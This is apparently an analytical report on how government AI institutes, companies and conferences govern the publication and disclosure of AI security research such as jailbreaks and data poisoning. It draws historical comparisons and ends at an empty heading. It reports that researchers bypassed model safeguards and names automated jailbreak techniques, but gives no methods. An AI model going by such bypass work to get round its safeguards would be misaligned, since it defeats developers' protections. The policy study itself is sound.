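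NIST's *Summary Report on Scientific Integrity*, an older account of the process, describes appeals going as far as NIST's Director. Under the policy at that time, about 2011, a senior manager also had to approve any agreement to work for another organisation that would delay publication until more than three months after the technical work ended. A 90-day embargo would just fit within that limit if it began on the day the experiments finished.

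NIST's order *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) requires timely clearance and forbids anyone to censor findings, delay them unreasonably or suppress them for political purposes. It covers political appointees as well as scientists, and it was already in force when NIST left the report on its October 2024 red-teaming exercise unpublished. If the motive was political, as the anonymous sources claimed, the decision is hard to reconcile with these rules.

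Those rules may have changed, because a May 2025 executive order required agencies to rewrite their scientific integrity policies and return to their January 2021 policies in the meantime. The detailed clearance procedure is in another NIST order. The 2024 document links to it on NIST's internal network, so a university may have to ask its NIST partner for a copy.

In May 2023, NIST surveyed its staff about how well clearance works and received 406 responses (Andrews and Zwolak, 2024, *NIST Scientific Integrity Program Annual Report*). About 60% agreed that clearance was transparent, but only 27% could predict how long it would take. Some complained that the editorial review was too slow and didn't fit academic publishing practices, and that NIST chose reviewers for their speed rather than their expertise. Only 46% agreed that managers consistently supported scientists who took defensible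 but controversial positions, although about another third felt unable to judge.

Only about 11% of NIST's federal employees answered the survey, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The survey also predates NIST's AI institute. NIST has since changed its review policy, so some of the complaints may be out of date. *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy* (Fung, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a new survey designed to measure the effect of the change.

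### Clearance in Britain

The Civil Service Management Code requires British civil servants, including those at UK AISI, to get clearance before publishing anything that draws on official information or experience. Unlike the Commerce Department's rule, it sets no deadline and does not separate scientific objections from political ones. Under another government protocol, departments should publish finished social research promptly. This might help a study on persuasion get published, but probably not a paper on jailbreaks.

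Before a project starts, a university should ask UK AISI to put in writing who will clear the manuscript, what they may object to and how long they will take. The university could reasonably ask for a decision within ten working days, with reasons for any refusal and a named person any of the authors can appeal to. The institute might want an exception for urgent security concerns, which would be fair as long as someone has to explain the concern to at least one person at the university.

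### What may a company check?

A company that gives researchers special access to a model often wants to read the paper before publication. Its right to do so depends on the access agreement. If the researchers used only the public website, the company generally has no such right, although sending it a draft may still be sensible.

The company's lawyers will probably look for trade secrets, such as the size of a model or the source of its training data, while its security staff look for details that would help an attacker. Reviewers might also catch mistakes, as when an engineer notices that the team tested a version of the model with a safeguard switched off. These are good reasons to let a company comment for a limited time.

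Letting a company approve the conclusions is much harder to defend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed in its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. It added that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. The disclosure at least let readers take the condition into account. A joint paper should include a similar statement if a company had any power over it.

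If a company objects, the team can usually appeal only to the contract. The parties could agree beforehand on a neutral expert who would decide within a few days whether a disputed passage was confidential. They should also run the checks at the same time, because three weeks at NIST followed by 30 days at a company would take 51 days, and the invented team has only 42.

### What do the conferences require?

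USENIX, a computing association, runs one of the leading security conferences. Under its preliminary rules for 2027, the programme committee judges whether a paper is original, relevant, rigorous, correct and clear, and may also reject it on ethical grounds. Authors have a week to answer the reviewers before the decision, which comes 100 days after the submission deadline. The rules do not provide for an appeal.

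In 2025 USENIX began to require a section on ethics in every paper. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. For 2026 authors also had to attest that they had considered the ethics of their research and of their plans after publication, according to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*. For 2027 USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Several of the researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed had warned that too many rules would lead to box-ticking, with authors getting a language model to write the section.

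The rules on sharing code and data have become more precise. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* once made any paper liable to immediate rejection if its authors did not share their artefacts, meaning the code, data and other material behind the results. The 2027 rules still require an appendix on artefacts, but they let authors withhold any that are too dangerous to publish. Authors should give such material to the reviewers in confidence if they can, and explain anything they leave out.

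NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, relies more on a checklist. It revises its rules each year, so the table shows those for 2025.

| | USENIX Security 2027 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Appendix encouraged; reviewers consider the ethics of every paper | Compulsory checklist; reviewers can refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers |
| Code and data | Compulsory appendix; whatever can be public must be public once the paper is accepted | Encouraged; required mainly where they are central, as in a new benchmark |
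| Dangerous material | Reviewers may see it in confidence | Authors describe their safeguards against misuse |
| Preprints during review | Allowed | Allowed |
| Time to a decision | 100 days | About four months |

USENIX also lets authors report flaws to companies or the public while their paper is under review. It sets no embargo, but authors can ask it to hold back an accepted paper until the conference opens. A paper accepted in December 2026 could stay off the website until 11 August 2027, which would give a slow company several more months to fix the flaw. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, posts submissions publicly during review, so a team under an embargo should not submit there until the embargo ends.

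USENIX excludes reviewers who work for an organisation that funds one of the authors. If the student has an Alignment Project grant, this could rule out staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which help fund the programme. USENIX's list of conflicts of interest does not include working for a company whose product the paper attacks. A reviewer from such a company would have to keep the flaw secret from her employer until publication. This is one more reason for the team to warn the companies before it submits the paper.

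### What peer reviewers cannot see

Reviewers can check a paper's reasoning and arithmetic without special access. They can ask for a control group or notice that the team tested too few prompts. But if they cannot use the model, they have to trust that it behaved as the authors describe. A company may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time reviewers read the paper.

When authors withhold prompts and answers, reviewers can miss mistakes that the authors missed too. Suppose the invented team makes 500 attempts on a model and uses a second AI system to judge the answers. The judge counts 100 successes, or 20%. It recognises every real success but wrongly counts 10% of the failures as successes, perhaps because the model sounded helpful while giving useless instructions. If *s* is the true number of successes, then *s* + 0.1 × (500 − *s*) = 100, so *s* is about 56 and the true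 success rate is about 11%. A reviewer who sees only the totals could not discover this error.

Reviewers may also miss selective reporting. A team might have tried 50 versions of a technique and reported only the one that worked best. Reviewers could ask how many it tried, but they could not check the reply without the records. On dangerous subjects, they may lack the expertise to tell whether a model's answer is harmful. A computer scientist can see that a model has answered a question about a pathogen without knowing whether the answer is correct.

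Institutes also publish many results in their own blog posts and reports, without outside peer review. This is much faster, and no journal could have matched the speed of UK AISI's report on Mythos. But readers have to rely on the institute's internal checks. NIST's procedure includes two technical reviewers, who may well be excellent, but their review is not independent because NIST picks them. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek was especially hard for outsiders to check because it relied partly on private benchmarks.

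### How reviewers could check more

Reviewers would not need to see every dangerous transcript. In the example, about 44 of the 100 counted successes were false, so a reviewer who read ten of them, chosen at random, would have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one false success. USENIX's confidentiality rules would allow this check. The conference should choose the sample, since the authors could otherwise pick their ten most convincing cases.

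Access to an unreleased model is harder to arrange. The company will want to know who is using it, but reviewers are anonymous and USENIX forbids authors to track them through their artefacts. The programme chairs could hold the account and pass on the reviewers' questions, but they would have to close the account afterwards. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, held workshops with 39 experts on outsiders' access to advanced models. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes RUSI's concern that evaluators may keep their access indefinitely, since there are no standard procedures for monitoring or revoking it.

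A second laboratory could also repeat the main experiment before publication. This is the strongest check, because the second team might notice an error that nobody would find by reading. It is also expensive, and the second team needs the same access and must observe the same embargo. The British and American institutes already test some models together, so they could replicate each other's most important results. Academics would still want somebody outside government to repeat the work occasionally.

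Releasing the evaluation code is less risky. The hypothetical team could publish the program that runs its tests and scores the answers, with harmless questions in place of the dangerous ones. Other researchers could then check the scoring for errors, though they couldn't reproduce the success rate. The team could also give reviewers the full method for the open-weight model, because reviewers can run that model on their own computers. If they got similar results, they would have more reason to believe the results for the two closed models.

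After USENIX accepts a paper, its authors can also ask a committee to test whether their artefacts work and reproduce the results. In 2026 USENIX allowed about six weeks for this, from 18 June to 29 July.

### Should AI research have a standard risk assessment?

Each of these checks has its own rules, and some papers go through almost none of them. In April 2025 a report led by the Alan Turing Institute recommended that the major AI journals and academic publishers standardise how they assess a paper's risks before publication, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*.

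The report, whose authors included academics at Cardiff, was mainly about the risk that hostile states would target British AI research to gain a technological advantage, according to Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025). The researchers found that awareness of the danger varied widely between universities. DIGIT reported that academics also struggle to predict how somebody might misuse their research, and to vet foreign partners without knowing the current threats. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* adds that academics have little incentive to follow the existing security guidance when they are under pressure to publish.

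The proposal was one of 13. Others would make security training a condition of grants and have Britain's protective security agency publish case studies of threats it has stopped. These would probably help more than a form alone, because a researcher who knows nothing about the threats will struggle to fill in a risk assessment properly.

A common standard could save authors some trouble. Hantke and colleagues found that the main security conferences have inconsistent ethics rules that change from year to year, so a team rejected by one conference may have to rewrite its ethics section for the next. Editors would also have an agreed way to handle a dangerous paper instead of improvising.

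A large machine-learning conference can receive more than 20,000 submissions. Spending 15 minutes assessing each one would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for three people, and most of the papers would have nothing to do with attacks. If authors first answered a few screening questions and only 2% of papers needed a four-hour assessment, the total would fall to about 1,600 hours, though this depends on authors answering honestly.

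The damage to open research could be worse than the delay. Almost any advance in AI might help a hostile state somehow, so a cautious editor could find a reason to object to much ordinary work. Junior researchers might avoid security topics if they thought a vague risk score could block their papers. An assessment aimed at hostile states could lead editors to treat foreign authors with more suspicion than their papers deserve. Withholding a paper on an attack can also leave defenders unaware of the attack. To limit these harms, publishers would need narrow criteria, a short deadline and an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

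Even a well-designed assessment by journals would come too late for many papers, because AI researchers often post a preprint months before a journal accepts their work. Publishers could ask authors to complete the assessment before posting a preprint, but they could not enforce this on someone who never submits to them. Universities and funders are in a better position to require it, since they deal with the researchers from the start.

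## What happened when governments reviewed academic research in earlier fields?

For about a decade, American cryptographers sent manuscripts to an intelligence agency to be checked for risks before publication. In 2011, an advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of risky influenza experiments. In 2019, OpenAI made its own decision to delay the release of a language model, which started much of the argument about what AI researchers should publish.

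### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, already regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that the two men had discovered the technique without using secret material. The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break. Hellman thought that businesses would need encryption as they came to rely on computers, and that the government would not provide it.

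In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society IEEE, giving only his home address, that papers planned for a symposium at Cornell might break arms export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research. A declassified NSA history says Meyer acted on his own, but adds that the agency was considering the same legal argument internally.

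Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that he could legally publish and that the university would defend him but could not go to jail for him. The lawyer advised against letting two doctoral students present their papers, partly because they were not employees and Stanford might have trouble justifying their legal bills. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Hellman gave the talk while the students stood on the stage. The government took no action.

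Officials also tried to control research through patents and grants. In 1978 the Patent Office forbade George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to tell anyone but federal agents about an encryption device he had invented. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed. The office gave no reason, end date or route of appeal, and withdrew the order that June after protests.

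The National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals but kept the final decision. In 1980 it approved a grant to Leonard Adleman despite the NSA's objection, so Pierce (1984) goes too far in concluding, in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, that the NSA had gained control of the foundation's cryptology grants. The grant did require Adleman to tell the foundation about any result that might need classification, and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same wording for its researcher Ronald Rivest and negotiated different terms.

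The NSA had already failed once to catch sensitive research by checking proposals. It had read an earlier funding application from Rivest and passed it without comment, because the wording was too general for its staff to see the danger. Rivest used the money to help invent RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption methods in the world.

### The voluntary scheme

Inman first had a bill drafted to let a government board restrict sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years, but it had no chance in Congress. He then turned to academics, and in 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members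 had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary.

It recommended a trial that worked like this:

1. The NSA would choose the subjects after consulting the technical societies, and invite authors to send in their manuscripts.
2. An author would send the manuscript to the agency and to a journal at the same time.
3. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted.
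4. An author who disagreed could appeal to five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
5. Authors and journals could still ignore the result.

Every member accepted the plan except Davida, whose invention the government had tried to keep secret. Even Hellman voted for it, after Inman lobbied him privately. In his dissent, Davida argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and that the NSA would use the group's report to justify government controls. The scheme never became compulsory, but Davida had some reason to worry, because the NSA's history describes it as "prior restraint", the legal term for stopping speech before publication.

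The NSA objected to few papers. By 1982 it had handled about 46 and found security problems in two, which it settled with the authors. By 1984 it had received about 200 and challenged nine, of which the authors changed six and withdrew three, according to *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93% of submissions. The rate of objections therefore seems to have risen from about 4% to 7%, though the agency may not have counted the same way each time.

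These figures may understate how restrictive the scheme was. They leave out authors who refused to take part or switched to a safer subject, and authors who expected an objection had a reason not to submit. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through, particularly since journals were reviewing the manuscripts at the same time. Pierce called the scheme a failure in 1984 and wanted a law providing for limited review, but OTA reported that some participants found it reasonably satisfactory.

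A dispute in 1989 showed how little control the NSA had over a paper once it had readers. Ralph Merkle had written a paper on fast encryption at Xerox. The company said the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper, while the agency said it had no record of a review. Merkle had asked colleagues for comments, and one of them gave the paper to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, reported that Merkle disagreed with Gilmore's action. Gilmore had heard that Xerox was protecting its business with the intelligence agencies, which Xerox denied.

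Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review lasted about a decade and "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. He also said that the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared, because foreign users were slow to adopt the new methods. If he faced the same choice again, he said, he would want to know how soon the academics could supply encryption good enough to protect companies and the government. Because Inman designed the policy, his account is fairly strong evidence that officials overestimated the harm of openness and underestimated its benefit to defenders.

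### The 1985 rule on fundamental research

The cryptographers' dispute was part of a larger one about Soviet access to American science. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, but that open university research was a minor source. It also recommended limiting the use of contract clauses to control scientific information, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

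President Reagan responded on 21 September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). It covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The general policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control, the government must use classification. Each agency should decide whether to classify a project before funding it, and should review its grants periodically. Under the directive, no "restrictions may be placed upon the conduct or reporting" of this research unless the government has classified it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

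The directive therefore leaves officials two main choices. They can classify the research, with all the procedures that involves, or leave it alone. They can't informally ban a paper merely because it worries them. AIP's editorial in *Physics Today*, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called the directive a milestone.

The exception for statutes is large because it covers the arms export law that Meyer cited. In *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published soon afterwards in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a critic complained of a loophole. The definition of fundamental research is also a weakness, because a university project may no longer qualify if the university signs a contract letting a sponsor block publication. The directive also does not help a researcher whose access a company has cut off.

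### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 rarely passed from person to person in nature, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The research might help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, but it might also help someone make one. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

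The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both projects, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could only advise, to read the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The journals agreed to wait, but *Science* wanted the government to produce a written plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them. Officials never managed to set up a workable system for this kind of tiered release.

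In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted a year. In February, a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. Fouchier's revision made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board had also heard more about the value of the work for tracking outbreaks. Board member Michael Osterholm complained that officials had arranged the meeting to get the result they wanted.

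Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he applied for under protest and received in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods. The request delayed the two papers by about half a year, but it could not keep the main finding secret, because Fouchier had described it at a conference in September 2011. The American government seems to have concluded that review at the manuscript stage comes too late. On the first day of the board's March meeting, the government issued a policy telling agencies to look for such risks in the research they were funding or considering.

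### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fluent paragraphs from a short prompt. It published a paper on the model and released a small version, but withheld the largest version, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. No government had asked it to withhold anything.

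OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the largest on 5 November. In the meantime it let researchers at four institutions, including Cornell, study the unreleased model under agreements with the company. The Cornell team found that readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing the largest model added little to the risk that readers would believe generated text. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had trained and released a model of the same size, about six months after OpenAI first withheld its own.

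*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) says that much of the debate over GPT-2 borrowed its ideas from computer security. It warns against applying those lessons directly, because publication probably improves security less in AI than in software. Software companies can patch a flaw once they know about it, but there is no similar fix for people believing a fake article. This argument is weaker for most jailbreaks, since the company that runs a chatbot can at least add a filter.

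The episode also drew attention to the options between full publication and silence. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) notes that AI researchers often did not choose the most open option even under the usual norms. Google, for instance, said that it weighed the scale of the risks and benefits, how unusual the work was and whether anything could reduce the harm. The NeurIPS conference began to require impact statements in 2020. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) records that the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year after advice from ethics reviewers.

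### How far do these cases apply to AI security?

All three cases involved dual use. The same encryption could protect a bank or a hostile government, and a safeguard bypass helps both the company trying to block it and the criminal trying to use it. In each case the people deciding had to guess at harms that had not yet happened. Inman and OpenAI both became less worried over time, but a pathogen could do so much damage that even one wrong guess would be unacceptable.

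Voluntary review could work in AI security too, at least among researchers who already deal with a government institute. The cryptographers' appeal panel is worth copying because most of its members came from outside the agency that had raised the objection. Under NIST's current clearance rules, a university co-author cannot appeal herself. The 60-day hold in Adleman's grant would suit the invented team less well, because its conference deadline is 42 days away.

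Expert reviewers are scarce in AI security, as they were in the earlier cases, but there are far more papers to review. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers in 1982, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Wallerstein warned that other fields lacked these advantages, and the big machine-learning conferences, with their thousands of submissions, don't have them either. The NSA also had unusual expertise because it used cryptography every day. The same work gave it a conflict of interest, since it benefited when other people's codes were weak. UK AISI has less reason to want flaws to remain, because its job includes helping companies fix them.

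Some proposals for AI go well beyond what the cryptographers accepted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would require organisations doing high-risk research to submit their results to a verification authority before publication. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the Atomic Energy Act, the American law on nuclear secrets, as a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research. It also notes that physicists voluntarily withheld important papers in 1940, including a report on how carbon absorbs neutrons. The nuclear comparison might suit a few results about weapons, but it is a poor model for jailbreaks because people can find them using an ordinary account.

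A bigger difference is who owns the systems being studied. Diffie and Hellman needed nothing from the NSA, and the influenza teams had the virus in their own laboratories. Researchers who study a closed AI model depend on its developer, which can end their access before there is a manuscript to review. NSDD-189 restrains the government, but the developer may have more power over the paper. The developer can also repair the model, while the NSA and the influenza board had no comparable fix for the people they were trying to protect.

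Checking papers at journals was useful when authors had to wait months for publication. Even then, some research got around the check through Fouchier's talk and Gilmore's network. In AI research, preprints would let far more get around it.

Findings about AI may also stay dangerous for less time than findings about cryptography. In 1982 the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030 and still used some equipment from shortly after the Second World War, so a published weakness could have harmed the agency for decades. A jailbreak may stop working when the company replaces the model a few months later. In that case a short embargo prevents most of the harm that permanent secrecy would, unless the attack also works on the new model or the old one was open-weight.

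## Have the partnerships changed how AI security research is published?

If governments had changed the field's publishing habits, more authors would state in their papers whom they told about a flaw and when. The gap between discovery and publication would probably grow, because companies need time to fix flaws. Authors might withhold more prompts and attack code, but share more of the software that runs and scores their tests. Conferences would start to add some of these practices to their rules.

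The strongest evidence that the partnerships have changed how AI security research is published would be researchers with no government ties adopting the same practices. An institute can require its own partners to follow its practices by contract, so their compliance doesn't show that those practices have become a norm.

Some of these signs are ambiguous. A gap of several months before publication could mean that companies were fixing a flaw or that an official was delaying the manuscript. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a way for language models to leak information. The researchers told 28 providers in June 2025 and published the paper in November. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral AI by September and Microsoft by October, while several other providers declined to fix it or never replied. The researchers coordinated their reports with Microsoft's security response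 centre, and their account of the disclosure does not mention a government institute.

### What have researchers measured?

No published study seems to have counted government co-authors in AI security research or interviewed the academics who work with them. A few studies come close. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and divides the credit for each one among its authors' institutions. On safety and reliability, it credits universities with the equivalent of 438 papers and companies with 255, but it has no category for governments.

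*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counts the AI preprints that academics and company researchers wrote together, and compares this with the number expected if authors paired up at random. The actual number was typically between a third and a half of the expected one. Researchers could repeat the comparison for government authors, but it would show only how often they write with academics, not whether the papers changed.

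In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) compared papers from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023 and found no significant difference in content between collaborations with industry and other papers. But they sorted papers by topic, so they would probably not have noticed if a paper left out its code or came out six months late.

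As a baseline for security research generally, *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that 257 of 1,154 papers (22%) from the four leading security conferences in 2024 mentioned disclosing a vulnerability. The share ranged from 16% at ACM CCS to 28% at USENIX Security. Many of the other papers presumably had no flaw to report, so the remaining 78% can't all be counted as failures to disclose.

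Practice is worse in research on AI agents that carry out cyber-attacks by themselves. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers on such agents. Although 57% of the papers acknowledged that the work could be misused, only 15% reported a concrete measure to prevent it. In nine papers, the researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned telling the model's provider, so private reporting had not become automatic. These researchers may not have thought to report the bypass because it was a tool for building the agent rather than their main finding.

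In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) tried out a set of yes-or-no markers on ten alignment papers. One paper met the standard for transparency, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing an independent check could be as high as 28%. He is now coding at least 30 papers with a second person. None of these studies separates papers with government authors from the rest, so they can't show whether the partnerships have changed how research is published.

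### What do the institutes' critics say?

Most published criticism of UK AISI is about its remit and its closeness to security agencies and companies. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move away from bias and transparency "disappointing", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). The AI Now Institute objected to the partnership with the defence ministry. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the change of remit gave the affected public fewer ways to challenge UK AISI, and notes that its independence has been questioned during parliamentary scrutiny.

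Parliament has also had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to see it for an inquiry into AI and work. The committee received no confirmation for almost two months, and the institute then proposed a date when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), told the institute's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". This is poor accountability, but it may be disorganisation rather than secrecy, and it is weak evidence of how the institute treats a co-author's manuscript.

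A related dispute concerns ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. After its chair, Matt Clifford, took a lobbying role at Anthropic, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote that keeping both posts created "a clear conflict of interest", according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from ARIA's projects reaching the company. A university could reasonably ask the same question of any public funder whose senior people also work for AI companies.

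None of these critics gives an example of UK AISI suppressing or rewriting an academic paper. The more serious reports come from the United States, where officials reportedly shelved NIST's red-teaming report and later told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

### Do the institutes spread good practice?

UK AISI's best claim to have changed how research is published is its software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its framework for testing language models, for anyone to use. It added dozens of ready-made tests that November and a library for experiments on controlling AI agents in October 2025, according to AISI. A doctoral student can use these tools without a contract or a security check. Even the critical *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* accepts that Inspect lets other countries share the institute's ability to test models.

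The AI Safety Institute also told prospective academic partners that they could share joint results through open-source code, public datasets or competitions as well as papers. It therefore probably did not want to keep academic work quiet.

But releasing a tool such as Inspect doesn't show that it changed how researchers publish. A researcher might use Inspect for its convenience and still publish a jailbreak without telling the developer. A better test would be whether, after adopting Inspect, researchers share more of the evaluation code for papers with no government authors than they did for similar papers before.

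The institute's claim is weaker for the disclosure of flaws. Software security had settled the basic procedure decades earlier, and Piao and colleagues found that at least twenty AI companies changed their rules on AI flaws in 2024. UK AISI and the NCSC published their joint proposals only in September 2025, so the proposals may have sped up a change already under way but can't have started it.

### Do the institutes bring secrecy into universities?

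Some real cases support this view. UK AISI's research agenda leaves out detail on dual-use science, and the competition data went to the two institutes but not to universities in general. Academics who learn something in confidence may also avoid the subject afterwards, even in their own projects, because they are no longer sure which of their ideas came from where, and nobody could detect this by reading papers.

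The institutes also have a lasting reason for caution, because companies might stop volunteering information to an institute that shared too much. Thurnherr (2025) raises this concern in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, which discusses exchanges between national institutes. She would share testing software and standards by default, but not unreleased models or the results of tests on them before their release. The concern should be greater for publication, since a public paper reaches far more people than a confidential exchange between governments.

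However, UK AISI sometimes publishes work that a secretive agency would withhold. In February 2026 it announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The code for the political persuasion study is also public, but the code for the data-poisoning work is not.

Universities were not especially open to begin with. In Happe and Cito's sample, 43% of the papers did not say whether the code was available, and only 7% gave security as a reason for withholding it or restricting access. A government partner might therefore make academics more explicit about what they leave out without making them leave out more. Testing this would require comparing papers on equally dangerous subjects, since a paper on pathogens is likely to omit more than one on a chatbot's politeness.

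### Do companies set the terms?

This explanation starts from the companies' control over access to unreleased models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier developers largely control what outsiders test and what they release publicly. All four belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so they have an interest in a stronger role for outside evaluators. Two also work for Humane Intelligence, which ran the NIST exercise whose report never appeared, so they have some experience of the problem.

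A company can influence a paper without forbidding anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how evaluators who hope to test a developer's next model may avoid findings that would annoy the developer. Closer access could make this worse. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

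*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests conditions for such work, including NDAs, limits on taking copies away and rules for reviewing or deleting evaluators' notes. With these conditions in place, a company may show evaluators much more than it otherwise would. The conditions would also make it hard for an academic to answer a peer reviewer's questions about an experiment months later, because her notes would be at the company or deleted.

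Researchers named as authors can still depend on others for access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces the roles of ten national institutes in three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In one test, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, prepared data in Kiswahili and became co-authors of the report, but there is no record that they ran a model. In twelve African evaluation projects, people who designed a test but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access it needed had partial independence at most. Many of UK AISI's university partners have more money than these projects, but they may similarly depend on somebody else's model.

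Company control explains a good deal about how tests of unreleased models are published, but much less about the many AI security studies that need no special access, including many jailbreak papers. The Whisper Leak team published even though some of the affected providers had refused to act. Universities can also influence companies. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts worried about the neutrality of industry research, but one thought that companies doing risky studies "should be more academic".

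### Was the field changing anyway?

The dates of changes to conference rules support this view. Hantke and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers and found that research ethics first appeared in USENIX Security's call in 2013, in NDSS's in 2015, and in those of IEEE S&P and ACM CCS in 2017. USENIX and IEEE S&P set up ethics committees in 2022, a year before the British government founded its institute.

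Ethics vocabulary became more common in the papers over the same period. Hantke and colleagues searched the text of papers at the four conferences and found almost none until the late 2000s. By 2024 it appeared in 22.3% of accepted papers. They left out 2025 because USENIX's new ethics requirement would have raised the count even if authors cared no more about ethics than before.

Hantke and colleagues also interviewed 20 researchers about the causes. Nine mentioned the flawed code that Minnesota researchers sent to Linux, and five mentioned the growth of the conferences, where submissions have more than doubled since 2020. Other explanations included the arrival of researchers from fields with stronger ethical traditions and the lack of ethics boards in many countries. The reported causes did not include government AI institutes. Twenty people can't represent the whole field, but some were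 in a good position to know the causes because they had chaired the conferences and made the rules.

There are two good replies. First, a general interest in ethics doesn't explain practices peculiar to AI, such as giving governments a private collection of attacks on AI agents. Second, most of this evidence comes from security conferences, but according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), researchers publish most AI safety work at machine-learning conferences. Those conferences have their own history and rules, so governments might have contributed to a change at NeurIPS even if they played no part in the same change at USENIX.

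### How could a study separate the explanations?

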